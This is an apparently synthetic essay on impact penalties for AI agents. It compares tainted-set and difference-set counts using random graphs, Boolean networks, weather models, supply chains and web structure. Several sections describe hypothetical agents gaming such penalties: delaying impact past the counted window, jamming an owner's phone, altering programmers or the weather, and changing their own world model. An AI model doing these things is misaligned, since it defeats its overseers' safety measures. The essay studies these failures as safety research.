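One possible fix is to subtract the marks that inaction would leave, which works if inaction marks only part of the world. Suppose inaction marks 900 variables, A marks those and 3 more, and B marks those and 60 more. Subtraction then restores the original counts of 3 and 60. But if inaction marks all 1,000, both counts fall to zero and the agent picks B. If inaction marks nothing, subtraction leaves the same fixed penalty on both actions.

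Another is to use the period before saturation, when B has still marked more than A. Suppose the number of marks triples at every step until it reaches 1,000:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks from A | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 | 1,000 |
| Marks from B | 60 | 180 | 540 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Difference | 57 | 171 | 513 | 919 | 757 | 271 | 0 |

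B starts with 20 times as many marks as A, which puts it log₃ 20, or about 2.7, steps ahead. The differences between their mark counts at each step add up to 2,688. If the penalty is μ per marked variable per step, B's total penalty is 2,688μ higher than A's, however long the marks last.

The difficulty is that μ also has to be low enough to permit A. Over a horizon of H steps, where H is at least 6, A's marks add up to 1,000H − 4,908. A beats inaction only if this total costs less than 10, so μ has to be below 10 / (1,000H − 4,908). The extra charge on B is then worth less than

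26,880 / (1,000H − 4,908),

which is close to 27/H when H is large. To make the agent choose A, it has to exceed B's 2-point lead in task score. This is possible up to H = 18, where μ has to lie between about 0.000744 and 0.000764. From H = 19 onwards, no μ works. Over 100 steps, the extra charge on B is worth less than 0.29 points, and over 1,000 steps less than 0.03.

Designers could give later steps less weight. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, some value of μ favours A however long the horizon is. If each counts for only 5% less, no value of μ works over an unlimited horizon. But the agent then also gives less weight to harm that develops slowly.

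Adding up the marks also rewards delay if the count stops at a fixed time. At H = 18 and μ = 0.00075, acting immediately scores about 0.18 for A and 0.17 for B. If the agent waits until 3 steps remain and then takes B, the marks add up to only 780 and the score is about 11.4, assuming waiting doesn't reduce the task score. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists a similar trick, in which an agent delays its impact until after the period its penalty covers.

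Designers could remove the advantage of waiting by measuring each action's effects for the same length of time after it. Krakovna and colleagues penalise delayed effects by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, starting from both its current state and the baseline state. The extra penalty on B would still shrink as the measurement period grew longer.

### Counting only what the agent can model

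An agent can calculate its penalty only from its beliefs about the world. If its model contains few links between variables, it may count 3 variables as affected by A and 60 as affected by B, even though both actions physically affect everything. The designers could test this agent at μ = 0.05, see it choose A, and conclude that the penalty works.

Yudkowsky warns that the agent may later learn a more accurate model, in which every action influences everything in its light cone. The penalty then no longer distinguishes between actions, so an agent that was safe in training becomes unsafe in use. He adds that this might happen only after the AI has become too intelligent for anyone to shut it down.

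How easily designers would notice the failure depends on how heavily inaction is penalised. If inaction carries no penalty, an agent with μ = 0.05 stops working when its model improves. Its designers would notice, but if they responded by lowering μ, the agent would then choose B. If inaction is penalised as much as acting, the agent switches from A to B without stopping first, so the designers get no such warning.

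Keeping the model crude is a poor solution. Lindner and colleagues agree that the pull towards inaction is stronger in agents that can predict detailed consequences, but point out that agents need this ability to avoid side effects. A robot that doesn't connect a smoke alarm's battery with the owner's safety has no reason to leave the battery in place. An advanced system may also change how it represents the world to predict better, and its designers would then no longer control the level of detail.

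The agent might even change its model to lower the penalty, R. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI calculates R with its own procedure for estimating probabilities, and ask what happens if it modifies that procedure. They are not fully reassured by the answer that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too.

### Cutting connections and freezing the surroundings

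An agent can also reduce its count by stopping marks from spreading. Suppose that at μ = 0.05, most marks reach the 1,000 variables through the owner, who notices the box and phones a friend. The robot can jam her phone first, which lowers its task score by 1 point. Either action then marks only 40 variables besides its own, so A scores 10 − 1 − (0.05 × 43) = 6.85, and B scores 12 − 1 − (0.05 × 100) = 6. The robot would have done nothing without the jamming, but now it isolates the owner and delivers the box carefully.

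Jamming the phone adds little to the penalty because a tracker that follows only actual events doesn't mark a friend who never gets the call. The difference set would include her if she would have received a call under the baseline. But penalising the difference set gives the agent a reason to keep everything on its baseline course. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken the null action. He also imagines one that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state it would otherwise have been in.

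A comment on the LessWrong post predicts that an AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects. The comment is about coarse-grained measures, which ignore small differences, so using such a measure may not remove the AI's incentive to cancel out these effects.

An inaction baseline can also give the agent a reason to undo its own work, as with the vase on the conveyor belt. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that this includes actions the agent took before the penalty applied, or when another incentive outweighed it. The agent then has a reason to reverse those actions as far as possible, regardless of the harm this causes.

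An agent with a series of tasks could also prepare for later ones. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, it sets up a weather-control system during its first task so that its later actions won't disturb the weather. Suppose each task offers the choice between A and B, with μ = 0.005 and a new baseline for each task. Without weather control, B scores 7 each time. If the system brings B's count back down to 60, B scores 11.7. Controlling the weather would therefore gain the agent about 42 points over nine later tasks.

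The agent has these incentives only if it can lower its penalty. If even the slightest gravitational influence counts, jamming a phone doesn't help, because the friend is counted as affected anyway. Ignoring tiny influences avoids saturation and lets the agent's choices change the count again, but it also gives the agent a reason to cut connections.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* points out that if the penalty exempts what other people and machines do, the agent has an incentive to get them to cause effects it would be penalised for causing itself.

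The same post proposes penalising any action that doesn't make the agent's goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Jamming the phone would be penalised because it doesn't help deliver the box. But this works only if actions are small enough to examine separately. If "jam the phone and deliver the box" counts as a single action, it avoids the penalty because it advances the task.

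## How a mark spreads through a connected system

Yudkowsky argues that taint saturates because of physics, since even a sneeze pulls slightly on distant atoms. Designers could ignore influences that small and track only ordinary ones, such as the effect of a room's warmth on a thermostat. Whether the tainted set saturates would then depend on how these ordinary influences connect.

A connected system can be described as a directed graph in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from u to v if v's next state depends on u. Given unlimited time, the tainted set contains every node that can be reached by following arrows from the action. Van der Hofstad and Pandey (2024), in *Are giants in random digraphs 'almost' local?*, call this set the starting node's out-component.

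### A threshold at one arrow per node

In the simplest random graph, every possible arrow exists with the same small probability. Let z be the average number of arrows leaving each node. Barbosa, Donangelo and Souza explain in *Directed cycles and related structures in random graphs* that a mark starting at one node reaches z others on average, then z² more, and so on. If z is below 1, these numbers shrink and the expected total is 1/(1 − z). At z = 0.9 that is 10 nodes, however large the graph. Even the largest out-component almost certainly grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of nodes.

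If z is above 1, the mark may still die out early by luck, but otherwise it spreads through a fixed share of the graph. Let θ be the chance that it takes off. It dies out only if the spread from every node it reaches next also dies out, which leads to

1 − θ = e^(−zθ).

The same θ is the share of the graph that the mark covers if it takes off.

| z | Chance of taking off, and share then covered | Average number of nodes covered otherwise |
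|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 17.6% | 10.7 |
| 1.5 | 58.3% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 79.7% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 94.0% | 1.2 |

In a large graph, outcomes between these two extremes are very unlikely. Barbosa and colleagues simulated graphs of 10,000 nodes and found that the largest out-components closely matched the formula.

In the earlier choice, action A directly marks 3 variables and action B marks 60. In a very large world with z = 0.9, A ends up with about 30 marks and B with about 600, so the penalty still favours A. With z = 2, there is only a 0.8% chance (0.203³) that all three of A's marks die out. Otherwise A marks about 80% of the world, as B does. At z = 1.1, A's marks die out 56% of the time and B's almost never do. A footprint-size penalty can therefore still separate the two actions just above the threshold, but only on average.

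When both actions spread widely, they also mark almost the same nodes. Above the threshold, the graph has a large core in which every node can reach every other, and van der Hofstad and Pandey note that all nodes in such a core have the same out-component. Two actions that start in the core therefore taint exactly the same nodes. At z = 2, the core contains θ², or about 63%, of all nodes.

Hubs, which are nodes with many more arrows than most, lower the threshold for a giant core. *Percolation of a strongly connected component in simple directed random graphs* (2020) shows that a giant core appears if the product of a node's incoming and outgoing arrow counts, averaged over all nodes, exceeds the average number of outgoing arrows. For example, if 1% of nodes have 20 arrows in each direction and the rest average half an arrow in each direction, with incoming and outgoing counts independent,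 the average node has only 0.7 arrows in each direction, but the average product is about six times that. The price of electricity is a hub, because many things affect it and it affects many things. *Random graphs as models of networks* shows that giant out-components appear at the same point as the core, so this condition applies to the tainted set too.

### Slower growth on a grid

A random graph has no distances, so a mark can jump anywhere in one step. Physical influences usually have to pass through the space in between. Suppose the world is a grid in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, including diagonal ones. After t steps, a mark can have moved t cells in either direction along each axis, so in d dimensions it can cover

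(2t + 1)^d cells.

After 10 steps this is 21 cells on a line, 441 on a flat grid and 9,261 in three dimensions. Without diagonal neighbours, the flat grid's total falls to 221, but it still grows with the square of t.

On a square grid of a million cells, a mark from the middle takes 500 steps to reach every cell. In a random network of a million nodes that each depend on three others, it typically takes about 14 steps to reach 99% of the nodes. A grid delays saturation but doesn't prevent it, and a small grid doesn't delay it for long. On a 26 by 26 board, the size used in later tests of side-effect penalties, a mark from the middle can reach every cell in 13 steps.

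Differences usually spread more slowly than marks. In *Butterfly effect and spatial structure of information spreading*, Liu, Willsher and colleagues (2021) simulated a row of 2,048 two-state cells, where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of four neighbours on either side. They ran two copies that started with one cell different and tracked where the copies diverged. A mark can spread four cells per step in each direction. With one setting of the rules, the edge of the differing region moved only 2.9 cells per step, and 48% of the cells inside the region differed at any moment. After 100 steps, a tracker would have marked 801 cells, but only about 280 would differ. With another setting, the difference spread briefly and then vanished, while the number of marked cells would have kept growing by eight per step.

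In physics, the butterfly velocity is the speed at which the edge of the differing region moves. *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) distinguishes it from the maximum speed that locality allows for any influence. The butterfly velocity depends on the system's state, such as its temperature, as well as on how its parts are connected. A taint tracker uses only the connections, so its marks can't show whether a disturbance will travel.

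A disturbance can also travel faster than the quantities the system carries. *Light-cone spreading of perturbations and the butterfly effect* (2017) describes a chain of tiny magnets in which magnetisation spreads by diffusion, so the distance it covers grows with the square root of time. However, the difference between two nearly identical copies of the chain spreads at a steady speed. A penalty based on how far conserved quantities such as magnetisation typically travel would therefore underestimate how much of the chain had changed.

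### Taint and difference in the same network

Random Boolean networks allow a direct comparison of the tainted set and the difference set. Stuart Kauffman introduced them in 1969 as models of gene regulation. Each node is on or off and takes inputs from K randomly chosen nodes. A randomly chosen rule determines the node's next state for each combination of inputs, and all nodes update together.

Researchers measure the difference set by running two copies of the network from slightly different states and counting the nodes whose states differ. *Regional Control of Probabilistic Cellular Automata* (2018) calls this the study of damage spreading, and calls a system chaotic if damage typically spreads through it. If the rules involve chance, both copies have to use the same random draws, because otherwise they would differ even without the initial change.

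In *Random Networks of Automata*, Derrida and Pomeau (1986) found a simple approximation for how the share of nodes that differ changes over time. Each node in the real network keeps the same inputs and rule, but the approximation gives every node new, randomly chosen ones at each step. This removes correlations between nodes, so the next share depends only on the current one.

The tainted share τ follows from the same approximation. A node is clean after a step only if all K of its inputs were clean, which has probability (1 − τ)^K. The new tainted share is therefore

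τ′ = 1 − (1 − τ)^K.

Let d be the share of nodes that differ between the two copies. If all of a node's inputs agree, its next state agrees too. If any input differs, the rule looks up two separate entries in its table. With unbiased random rules, each entry is on or off with equal probability, so the two entries differ half the time. Derrida and Pomeau's equation is therefore

d′ = ½(1 − (1 − d)^K).

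The two equations differ only in the factor of ½. The table shows its effect when one node in a thousand starts out both tainted and different.

| Step | Tainted, K = 3 | Different, K = 3 | Tainted, K = 2 | Different, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 2.4% | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 100% | 10.3% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 100% | 26.7% | 100% | 0.1% |
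| 20 | 100% | 36.3% | 100% | 0.1% |

With K = 3, taint passes 99% at the eighth step, when only 2.4% of nodes differ. That share grows by about half at each step until it starts to level off, and settles at (3 − √5)/2, or 38.2%.

With K = 2, taint takes 13 steps to pass 99%, but the difference shrinks towards zero, because the equation simplifies to d′ = d − d²/2. A difference that starts at one node in a thousand takes about 2,000 steps to halve. A network with K = 2 is exactly on the boundary between damping differences and amplifying them.

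This boundary comes from how two-input rules respond when one input changes. Aldana, Coppersmith and Kadanoff sort the 16 possible rules into classes in *Boolean Dynamics with Random Couplings*. Two ignore both inputs, and four depend on only one. Eight resemble AND, where one input matters only if the other has a particular value. The last two, such as "exactly one input is on", change their output whenever a single input changes. Averaged over all 16 rules, flipping one input changes the output half the time. A node feeds K others on average, so one differing node causes about K/2 new differences, which is exactly 1 when K = 2.

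Simulations mostly support the approximation. Derrida and Pomeau compared it with earlier runs of Kauffman's networks that measured how far a network's state moved between its 24th and 25th steps. The approximation predicts that this distance settles at the same value as the difference between two copies. For K = 3 the runs gave 0.37 against a prediction of 0.382, and for K = 5 they gave 0.485 against 0.481. For K = 2 they gave 0.113 against a prediction of zero, but the spread was 0.097 and the networks had only 108 nodes. *Perturbation propagation in random and evolved Boolean networks* (2009) also reports good agreement over several steps in fairly small networks.

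### Rich worlds and chaotic worlds

Squires, Ott and Girvan (2012), in *Dynamical Instability in Boolean Networks as a Percolation Problem*, connect the difference set to reachability. When each node responds to a change in its inputs with probability q, the long-run share of nodes that differ can be found by deleting nodes at random so that each survives with probability q. It equals the share of the original network that lies in the giant out-component of what remains. With unbiased rules, q is ½, so the difference set spreads as if half the nodes were missing, while taint spreads through all of them.

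Squires and colleagues tested this in networks of 100,000 nodes. The two quantities matched well on average but sometimes diverged in individual networks, especially near the threshold, mainly because a network with fixed rules can settle into a small set of states that doesn't represent the whole. When the researchers also averaged over related sets of rules, the match was excellent in networks well above the threshold.

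A network can therefore have many connections without being chaotic. If each entry in a rule's table is "on" with probability p, then a changed input changes the output with probability q = 2p(1 − p). Derrida and Pomeau replace the ½ in their equation with this value. Differences grow only if Kq is above 1. With K = 5 and p = 0.9, q is 0.18, so each difference causes 0.9 others on average. Taint still fills this network faster than it does one with K = 3.

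Suppose A and B act in a network of this kind with 1,000 nodes. Within five steps, each has tainted more than 99% of the network, so a penalty on the tainted set is nearly the same for both. After ten steps, about 1 node still differs because of A and about 12 because of B, so a penalty on the difference set is still lower for A.

The difference set also fails in the chaotic network with K = 3. After 25 steps, both actions typically leave about 382 of the 1,000 nodes different. A's three initial differences have about a 7% chance of dying out early, but otherwise the count no longer depends on which action the agent took.

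The plateau is as low as 38% partly because each node is either on or off, and two unrelated on-or-off values agree half the time by chance. In the averaged approximation, a penalty that counted every node that differed at any point during ten steps on the plateau would be close to saturation, counting more than 99% of nodes.

More detailed variables also make chaos more likely. If each node had ten possible values and an unbiased random rule, a changed input would change the output 90% of the time. Each difference would then cause 1.8 others on average, even with K = 2, and the share of nodes that differ would settle at 89%. If designers describe the world in finer detail, a set of differences that would have shrunk may therefore saturate instead.

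Some rules are less sensitive to individual inputs. Brewster and Cluzel (2026), in *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters*, studied networks whose nodes add up weighted inputs and switch on or off according to the sign of the total. Changing one input rarely switches a node that has many, so these networks become chaotic only above an average of about 4.2 inputs per node. *Criticality in Random Threshold Networks* gives the expected number of new differences in such networks as the average connectivity multiplied by the average sensitivity to a single flipped input.

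Brewster and Cluzel's main experiments used networks of 5,000 nodes with an average of 12.2 inputs each. Such networks are on the chaotic side of the boundary, but slightly different starting states led to lasting differences at only about a fifth of the nodes. The researchers also applied ten shocks, each of which changed the strength of every outgoing connection from 50 nodes. Roughly half the network did not respond appreciably to any of them. A mark that did not die out early would reach more than 99.99% of such a network, according to the formula for random graphs.

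Even in this chaotic network, the set of nodes that changed still revealed a lot about the cause. By observing eight well-chosen nodes, Brewster and Cluzel could identify which shock had occurred, or that none had, with 94% accuracy when every trial started from a random state. Observing the eight most sensitive nodes gave only 70% accuracy, because nodes that react to almost everything do little to distinguish one shock from another. Counting the changed nodes discards this information. A penalty could use it, but someone would have to decide which changes matter.

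### What stops the spread

**Disconnected parts.** A mark can't spread between two networks with no arrows connecting them, however dense each one is. Van der Hofstad and Pandey prove that a single giant core forms in a wide class of random graphs, but only if almost all pairs of nodes with large in- and out-components can reach each other. Two separate networks of similar size fail this condition. Such gaps are hard to maintain in an occupied house, since one person who talks to both neighbours connects them.

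Some parts of a system, such as an archive that nobody reads, can collect marks without passing any on. More generally, Barbosa and colleagues define a knot as a group of nodes that can all reach each other but can't reach anything outside the group. An action inside a knot can taint everything in it and nothing else. A simulation that sends no output to the outside world works this way.

Time also lets a mark spread in only one direction. *Spreading Processes and Large Components in Ordered, Directed Random Graphs* (2012) studies graphs in which arrows run only from earlier nodes to later ones. The share of the graph that the first node can reach jumps from negligible to substantial when the probability of each arrow is about ln n / n. At that point the first node has about ln n arrows, or 7 in a graph of a thousand nodes and 14 in a graph of a million. At half that probability, a mark on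 the first node of the larger graph reaches only about 1,000 nodes. Ruling out loops therefore raises the threshold above one arrow per node, but the threshold grows only slowly with the size of the graph.

If a node's next state doesn't depend on its tainted inputs, a precise tracker can leave the node clean. In the network with K = 2, if the tracker skipped every input that a rule never uses, the tainted share would settle at 80% instead of 100%, while the difference would still die away. Most of the gap between the two sets would therefore remain even if the tracker followed only the inputs each rule uses.

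The rest of the gap comes largely from inputs that matter only some of the time. Squires and colleagues examine canalizing rules, in which one input acts as a master switch. If a heater's main switch is off, for example, changing the thermostat has no effect. A tracker can detect this only by checking the switch's current position, because the wiring diagram still has an arrow from the thermostat to the heater.

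To clear a mark, overwriting also has to happen for reasons unconnected with the agent. If the owner was going to repaint a wall anyway, the new paint removes any trace of the robot's scuff, but if she repaints it because of the scuff, the new paint is tainted through an implicit flow.

Stopping the count early limits a mark's spread much more on a grid than in a random network. If the mark starts at one point in a system of a million, after ten steps it covers at most 441 cells of a flat grid, but about 57,000 nodes of a random network with K = 3. Four steps later, it covers at most 841 cells of the grid and 99% of the random network. Shared systems such as phone networks and markets add long-distance links, which make the world more like the random network. Noise can weaken the influence that travels along a path, but it doesn't slow the mark.

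## Measured spread in weather, markets and the web

Researchers choose the connections in a random graph, and real systems may be connected differently, so some researchers have mapped the actual links between web pages and trade between firms. It is harder to observe how a disturbance grows, because nobody can rerun the weather or an economy with one thing changed. Most of the evidence on growth comes from simulations, although one experiment let real people use several copies of the same music website.

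### How far links lead on the web

In *Graph structure in the web*, Broder, Kumar and colleagues analysed a crawl from May 1999 with 203 million pages and 1,466 million links. Starting from each of 570 randomly chosen pages, they followed links forward until they found no new pages. Some searches died out, usually after fewer than 90 pages, while the others reached about 100 million. Random graphs above the threshold show the same split, with some marks dying out and others spreading widely.

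The web was much less saturated than a random graph with the same number of links per page, about 7.2. In such a graph, a mark that spreads beyond its first few nodes covers 99.9% of the nodes. On the web, a search that spread beyond its first few pages covered only 49%, because many routes ran one way. About 56 million pages formed a core of the kind found in random graphs. Another 43 million led into the core but couldn't be reached from it, and a further 43 million could be reached from the core but didn't lead back. Many of these were corporate sites that linked only to their own pages. The remaining 61 million lay on side branches or were disconnected. A path led from one randomly chosen page to another only 24% of the time.

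These searches measure only reachability. A link lets a reader move from one page to another, but a change to the first page need not alter the second. The number of reachable pages is also almost useless for judging the size of a change. Every core page led to exactly 99,630,178 pages, so correcting a typo on one core page would get the same count as replacing the whole text of another. Pages that led into the core reached the same 99.6 million and, on average, only 173 more. The count does separate core pages from dead ends, but that difference comes from a page's position in the link network, not from any change made to the page.

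Blocking the most popular pages wouldn't have split the web into small, separate pieces. When Broder and colleagues removed all links to pages with five or more incoming links, 59 million pages still formed a single connected piece. But the test ignored the direction of links, so it doesn't show how far a mark could still have spread.

### Firms with the same reach and very different effects

Trade between firms is closer to real influence, since a factory that doesn't receive its parts may have to stop. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records to reconstruct the trade among 91,595 Hungarian firms in 2017. About 26% of them (roughly 24,000) formed a core linked by chains of sales, so a mark on any firm in the core would spread to the same set of firms.

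The researchers then simulated the failure of each firm in turn. In their main scenario, the scarcest essential input limits a manufacturer's output. A tyre maker without rubber makes no tyres, but one without consultants can carry on for a while. Shops and service firms lose output gradually as their inputs disappear. Losses travel both to customers who lack supplies and to suppliers who lose orders. Once they stop spreading, the damage from firm i's failure is

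ESRIᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − hⱼ).

Here wⱼ is firm j's share of all sales in the network, and hⱼ is the fraction of its output that remains. The economic systemic risk index (ESRI) measures the size of the effect, not the number of firms affected.

The failure of any one of 32 firms would reduce the network's output by about 23%. Only 165 firms would each reduce it by more than 1%, and the median firm would reduce it by less than two millionths. The most damaging failures are thus more than 100,000 times as damaging as the median one. Reachability doesn't show this difference. The roughly 24,000 core firms all have the same reach, but at least 99% of them would each reduce output by less than 1%.

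The size of the losses also depends on the assumptions about production. If every input is essential to every firm, 66 firms each have an effect of about 42%. If no input is essential, losses are much smaller and the group of exceptionally damaging firms disappears. The arrows between firms are the same in all these scenarios, so a count of reachable firms would not change.

The index also gives nearly the same value to all 32 firms at the top, although their sizes differ by a factor of up to about 10,000. The equal scores are informative here because about two-thirds of these firms depend on each other so heavily that if one fails, the others fail with it, and the rest are suppliers those firms can't do without. A small supplier can therefore cause as much damage as a large manufacturer, and a penalty should treat the two failures alike. A firm's position in the network can also change quickly.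 Of the 32 firms at the top in 2016, 12 were no longer there a year later.

Diem and colleagues compared three shocks to the makers of electronic components, each equal to 18% of the sector. One reduced every firm's production evenly, another shut down a single firm, and the third cut 59% of another firm's production. The shocks affected other sectors very differently, but they would look identical in a model with one variable for the whole sector. Treating a whole room as one variable hides the differences between actions in the same way.

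The study simulates losses on a real network. Its exact percentages are uncertain because the model keeps trading relationships fixed and leaves out imports and exports, which matter a lot in a small, open economy like Hungary's. The finding that failures with equal reach cause very unequal damage is less uncertain, because it appears even though the researchers used the same rules for every firm's failure.

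### Numerical noise in a weather model

Weather researchers often run a model twice, changing one thing in the second run to see what else changes. A designer would calculate a difference set the same way. In *The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments*, Ancell changed the soil moisture in one part of a simulated region and compared surface temperatures with those in an unchanged run. The table gives the size of the difference in millionths of a degree.

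| Minutes after the start | At the source | 500 km away | 1,000 km away | 1,500 km away | 2,000 km away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 179,000 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 288,000 | 47 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 60,000 | 48 | 68 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 | 70,000 | 61 | 13 | 55 | 12 |

Damp soil can't affect the air 500 kilometres away within ten minutes. The disturbance moved at about 3,800 kilometres per hour, roughly three times the speed of sound. *Seeding Chaos* (Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues, 2018) attributes this speed to the model's arithmetic. The model calculates each grid point's next state from values at several surrounding points, so numerical errors can cross many points at each time step. Their speed depends on the program, not the air. The researchers found no way to prevent this in the Weather Research and Forecasting Model, even with techniques that smooth out small fluctuations.

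The noise probably stays too small to matter in dry weather, but it grows in thunderstorms and heavy rain. Rainfall in Ancell's two runs began to differ after two to three hours, and *Seeding Chaos* describes differences that become, within a day, as large as the presence or absence of a rotating thunderstorm. Someone studying how irrigation affects distant weather could therefore conclude that the irrigation caused a storm that numerical noise had produced.

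An agent that used such a model to calculate its side effects would face the same problem. Any change to the starting conditions, however small, soon alters every part of the simulated region, so a count of differing grid points would saturate before real influence had time to arrive. In the table above, a cut-off of a thousandth of a degree would leave only the source, but a few hours later storms could carry the noise past that cut-off. A related talk, *The Issue of Chaos Seeding within Experiments* (Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues, 2018), proposes two statistical techniques that may filter out the noise, though both add a judgement about which differences are real.

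### From a thunderstorm to the whole planet

Small differences in simulations also grow through atmospheric processes unrelated to numerical noise. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig describe three stages of this growth. Tiny differences first grow inside storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two nearly identical simulations no longer match. Waves and outflowing air then carry the differences into the surroundings. Finally, the differences grow in large weather systems and, after about two weeks, affect even the largest planetary patterns.

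To observe the early stages, Selz and Craig ran five nearly identical forecasts in ICON, a conventional physics-based model, with a grid spacing of 2.5 kilometres. The starting differences were a thousandth of the normal uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. They measured how far the forecasts diverged by adding the variances of the two horizontal wind components, u and v:

DKE = var(u) + var(v).

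This quantity, called difference kinetic energy, measures how large the differences are, not how many there are. It rose about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. After two days, growth slowed to one doubling per day, and at that rate another 100,000-fold rise would take more than 16 days. Very small disturbances therefore catch up quickly with larger ones. If one agent disturbs the air a thousand times less than another, its effects take longer to become large, but the extra delay is much shorter than steady daily doubling would suggest.

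A difference can spread widely yet stay small for days. Lloveras (2023) cites an earlier simulation by Selz and Craig of summer storms over Europe, which added random temperature differences of about a hundredth of a degree at every grid point. After two and a half days, the height of a standard pressure level about 5.5 kilometres up had changed by at most 5 metres at broad scales. A penalty that ignored changes of that size could still distinguish between actions at that point, but a count of every differing grid point could not.

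Researchers disagree about how much these tiny differences matter to forecasting. Durran and Weyn (2016) argue that slight errors at larger scales would swamp butterfly-sized errors, and their simulations of thunderstorms support this. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that error growth from the smallest scales dominates only once the initial uncertainty falls to about a tenth of its present level. Both points are about forecasters, who don't know the exact state of the air. They give less reason to dismiss tiny differences in a difference set, because its two courses of events start from the same state except for the agent's action.

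### Learned models that understate the growth

An agent might predict the weather with a learned model instead of a physics-based one. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested a learned model, Pangu-Weather, and found that small initial differences grew only slowly. They later studied six models with a range of designs, and none reproduced the butterfly effect's fast early growth in a physically consistent way.

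Some of the six models showed no fast growth at all. Others did, but the differences were scattered evenly, like noise, whereas in ICON they clustered where rain was falling. In two models, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. Coarse resolution alone doesn't explain the failure, since ICON still showed some fast growth with a grid spacing of 80 kilometres. Selz and Craig suspect the cause is the training data.

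In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained neural networks of identical design on different amounts of detail. In networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Networks trained on every variable at the shortest interval did show rapid error growth, but the first group's forecasts were about seven times more accurate.

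The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no fast growth. The one-hour version showed growth that resembled the butterfly effect but gave useful forecasts for only 2 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim this growth was physically correct. The one-hour version produced more small-scale variation than real weather data contain, and its early growth didn't always occur where rain was falling.

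This matters for a penalty because the most accurate forecasting models may be the ones that understate how much differences grow. In such a model, an action that disturbs the air a thousand times less than another still has roughly a thousandth of the effect many days later. The penalty may therefore appear to work in tests, as it may when an agent's model has too few links between variables. All of this evidence comes from comparing one kind of simulation with another, though, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that a learned model isn't necessarily wrong just because it disagrees with a conventional one.

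### Steering a simulated hurricane

The direction of a small change can matter more than its size. Hurricane Fiona moved north towards Canada in September 2022. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used NeuralGCM, a weather model with a learned component, to search for a small change in the preceding conditions that would send the storm to the east coast of the United States instead. They found one after 1,000 rounds of adjustment. Two days into the altered forecast, the storm had turned west and its central pressure had fallen to 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast.

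They also made 1,000 forecasts from random temperature changes of about the same average size. None came close to the redirected storm in position or strength. A penalty that counted every grid point that differed from the original forecast would probably score the redirected hurricane about the same as any of these random forecasts. It would therefore fail to single out the one change designed to bring a hurricane ashore, the kind of case Yudkowsky worried about.

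Real storms may be harder to steer than the simulated one. The result comes from NeuralGCM, a model whose grid is too coarse to resolve the hurricane's core and in which Selz and Craig found no realistic butterfly effect. The redirected forecast also required an unusually cold mass of air, near the limit of past observations for the time of year.

### Eight copies of a music market

Researchers can start several copies of a market from the same conditions, which they can't do with the atmosphere. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The site assigned each of the others to one of eight separate copies of the market, where they could also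 see how often earlier participants in that copy had downloaded each song. Every copy began with the same songs and no downloads.

A song's success varied more between copies of the site when participants could see the download counts, and still more when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could end up almost anywhere. Watts later described one song that came first in one copy and fortieth in another.

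Music Lab used the choices of real people to measure how much copies differed. It did not measure the effect of a single action, because different people took part in each copy. Two copies would have ended with different download totals for most songs even if nobody had interfered with either, unlike two runs of a simulated network with the same random draws.

A count of what was affected would therefore reveal little about an intervention. Suppose one agent adds a single fake download at the start of one copy, while another agent adds a thousand. Everyone who arrives later sees the altered totals, so both agents taint the same people. In either case, comparing the copy with another would also show differences in most of the 48 songs. The thousand downloads would probably change which songs succeeded far more than the single one. To detect this, researchers would have to run many copies with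 and without the fake downloads and compare how much each song's typical market share moved.

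## Over-tainting inside computer programs

Saturation is easier to study in a program than in the weather or a market, because an engineer can read from the instructions what each value depends on and run them again under a different propagation rule. Al-Saleh and Crandall's *On Information Flow for Intrusion Detection* lists five kinds of dependence that a complete tracker would have to follow. A program can copy a value, compute with it, read from an address based on it, write to such an address, or use it to choose between branches. Practical trackers follow copying and computing but ignore or restrict the others. If a tracker marks every value that depends on a marked one through an address or a branch, everything in the computer soon carries the mark.

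### Values fetched through a marked address

When someone presses a key, the computer receives a number for that key and looks up the letter in a table:

```
letter = layout[key]
```

Suppose the keyboard is the source, so `key` carries a mark. The letter itself comes from `layout`, which was in memory before anyone typed and has no mark. A tracker that follows only copying and computing therefore leaves `letter` clean, although it reveals which key the person pressed. Pointer tainting adds a rule to close this gap: a value fetched through a marked address becomes marked. (A pointer is a stored address.)

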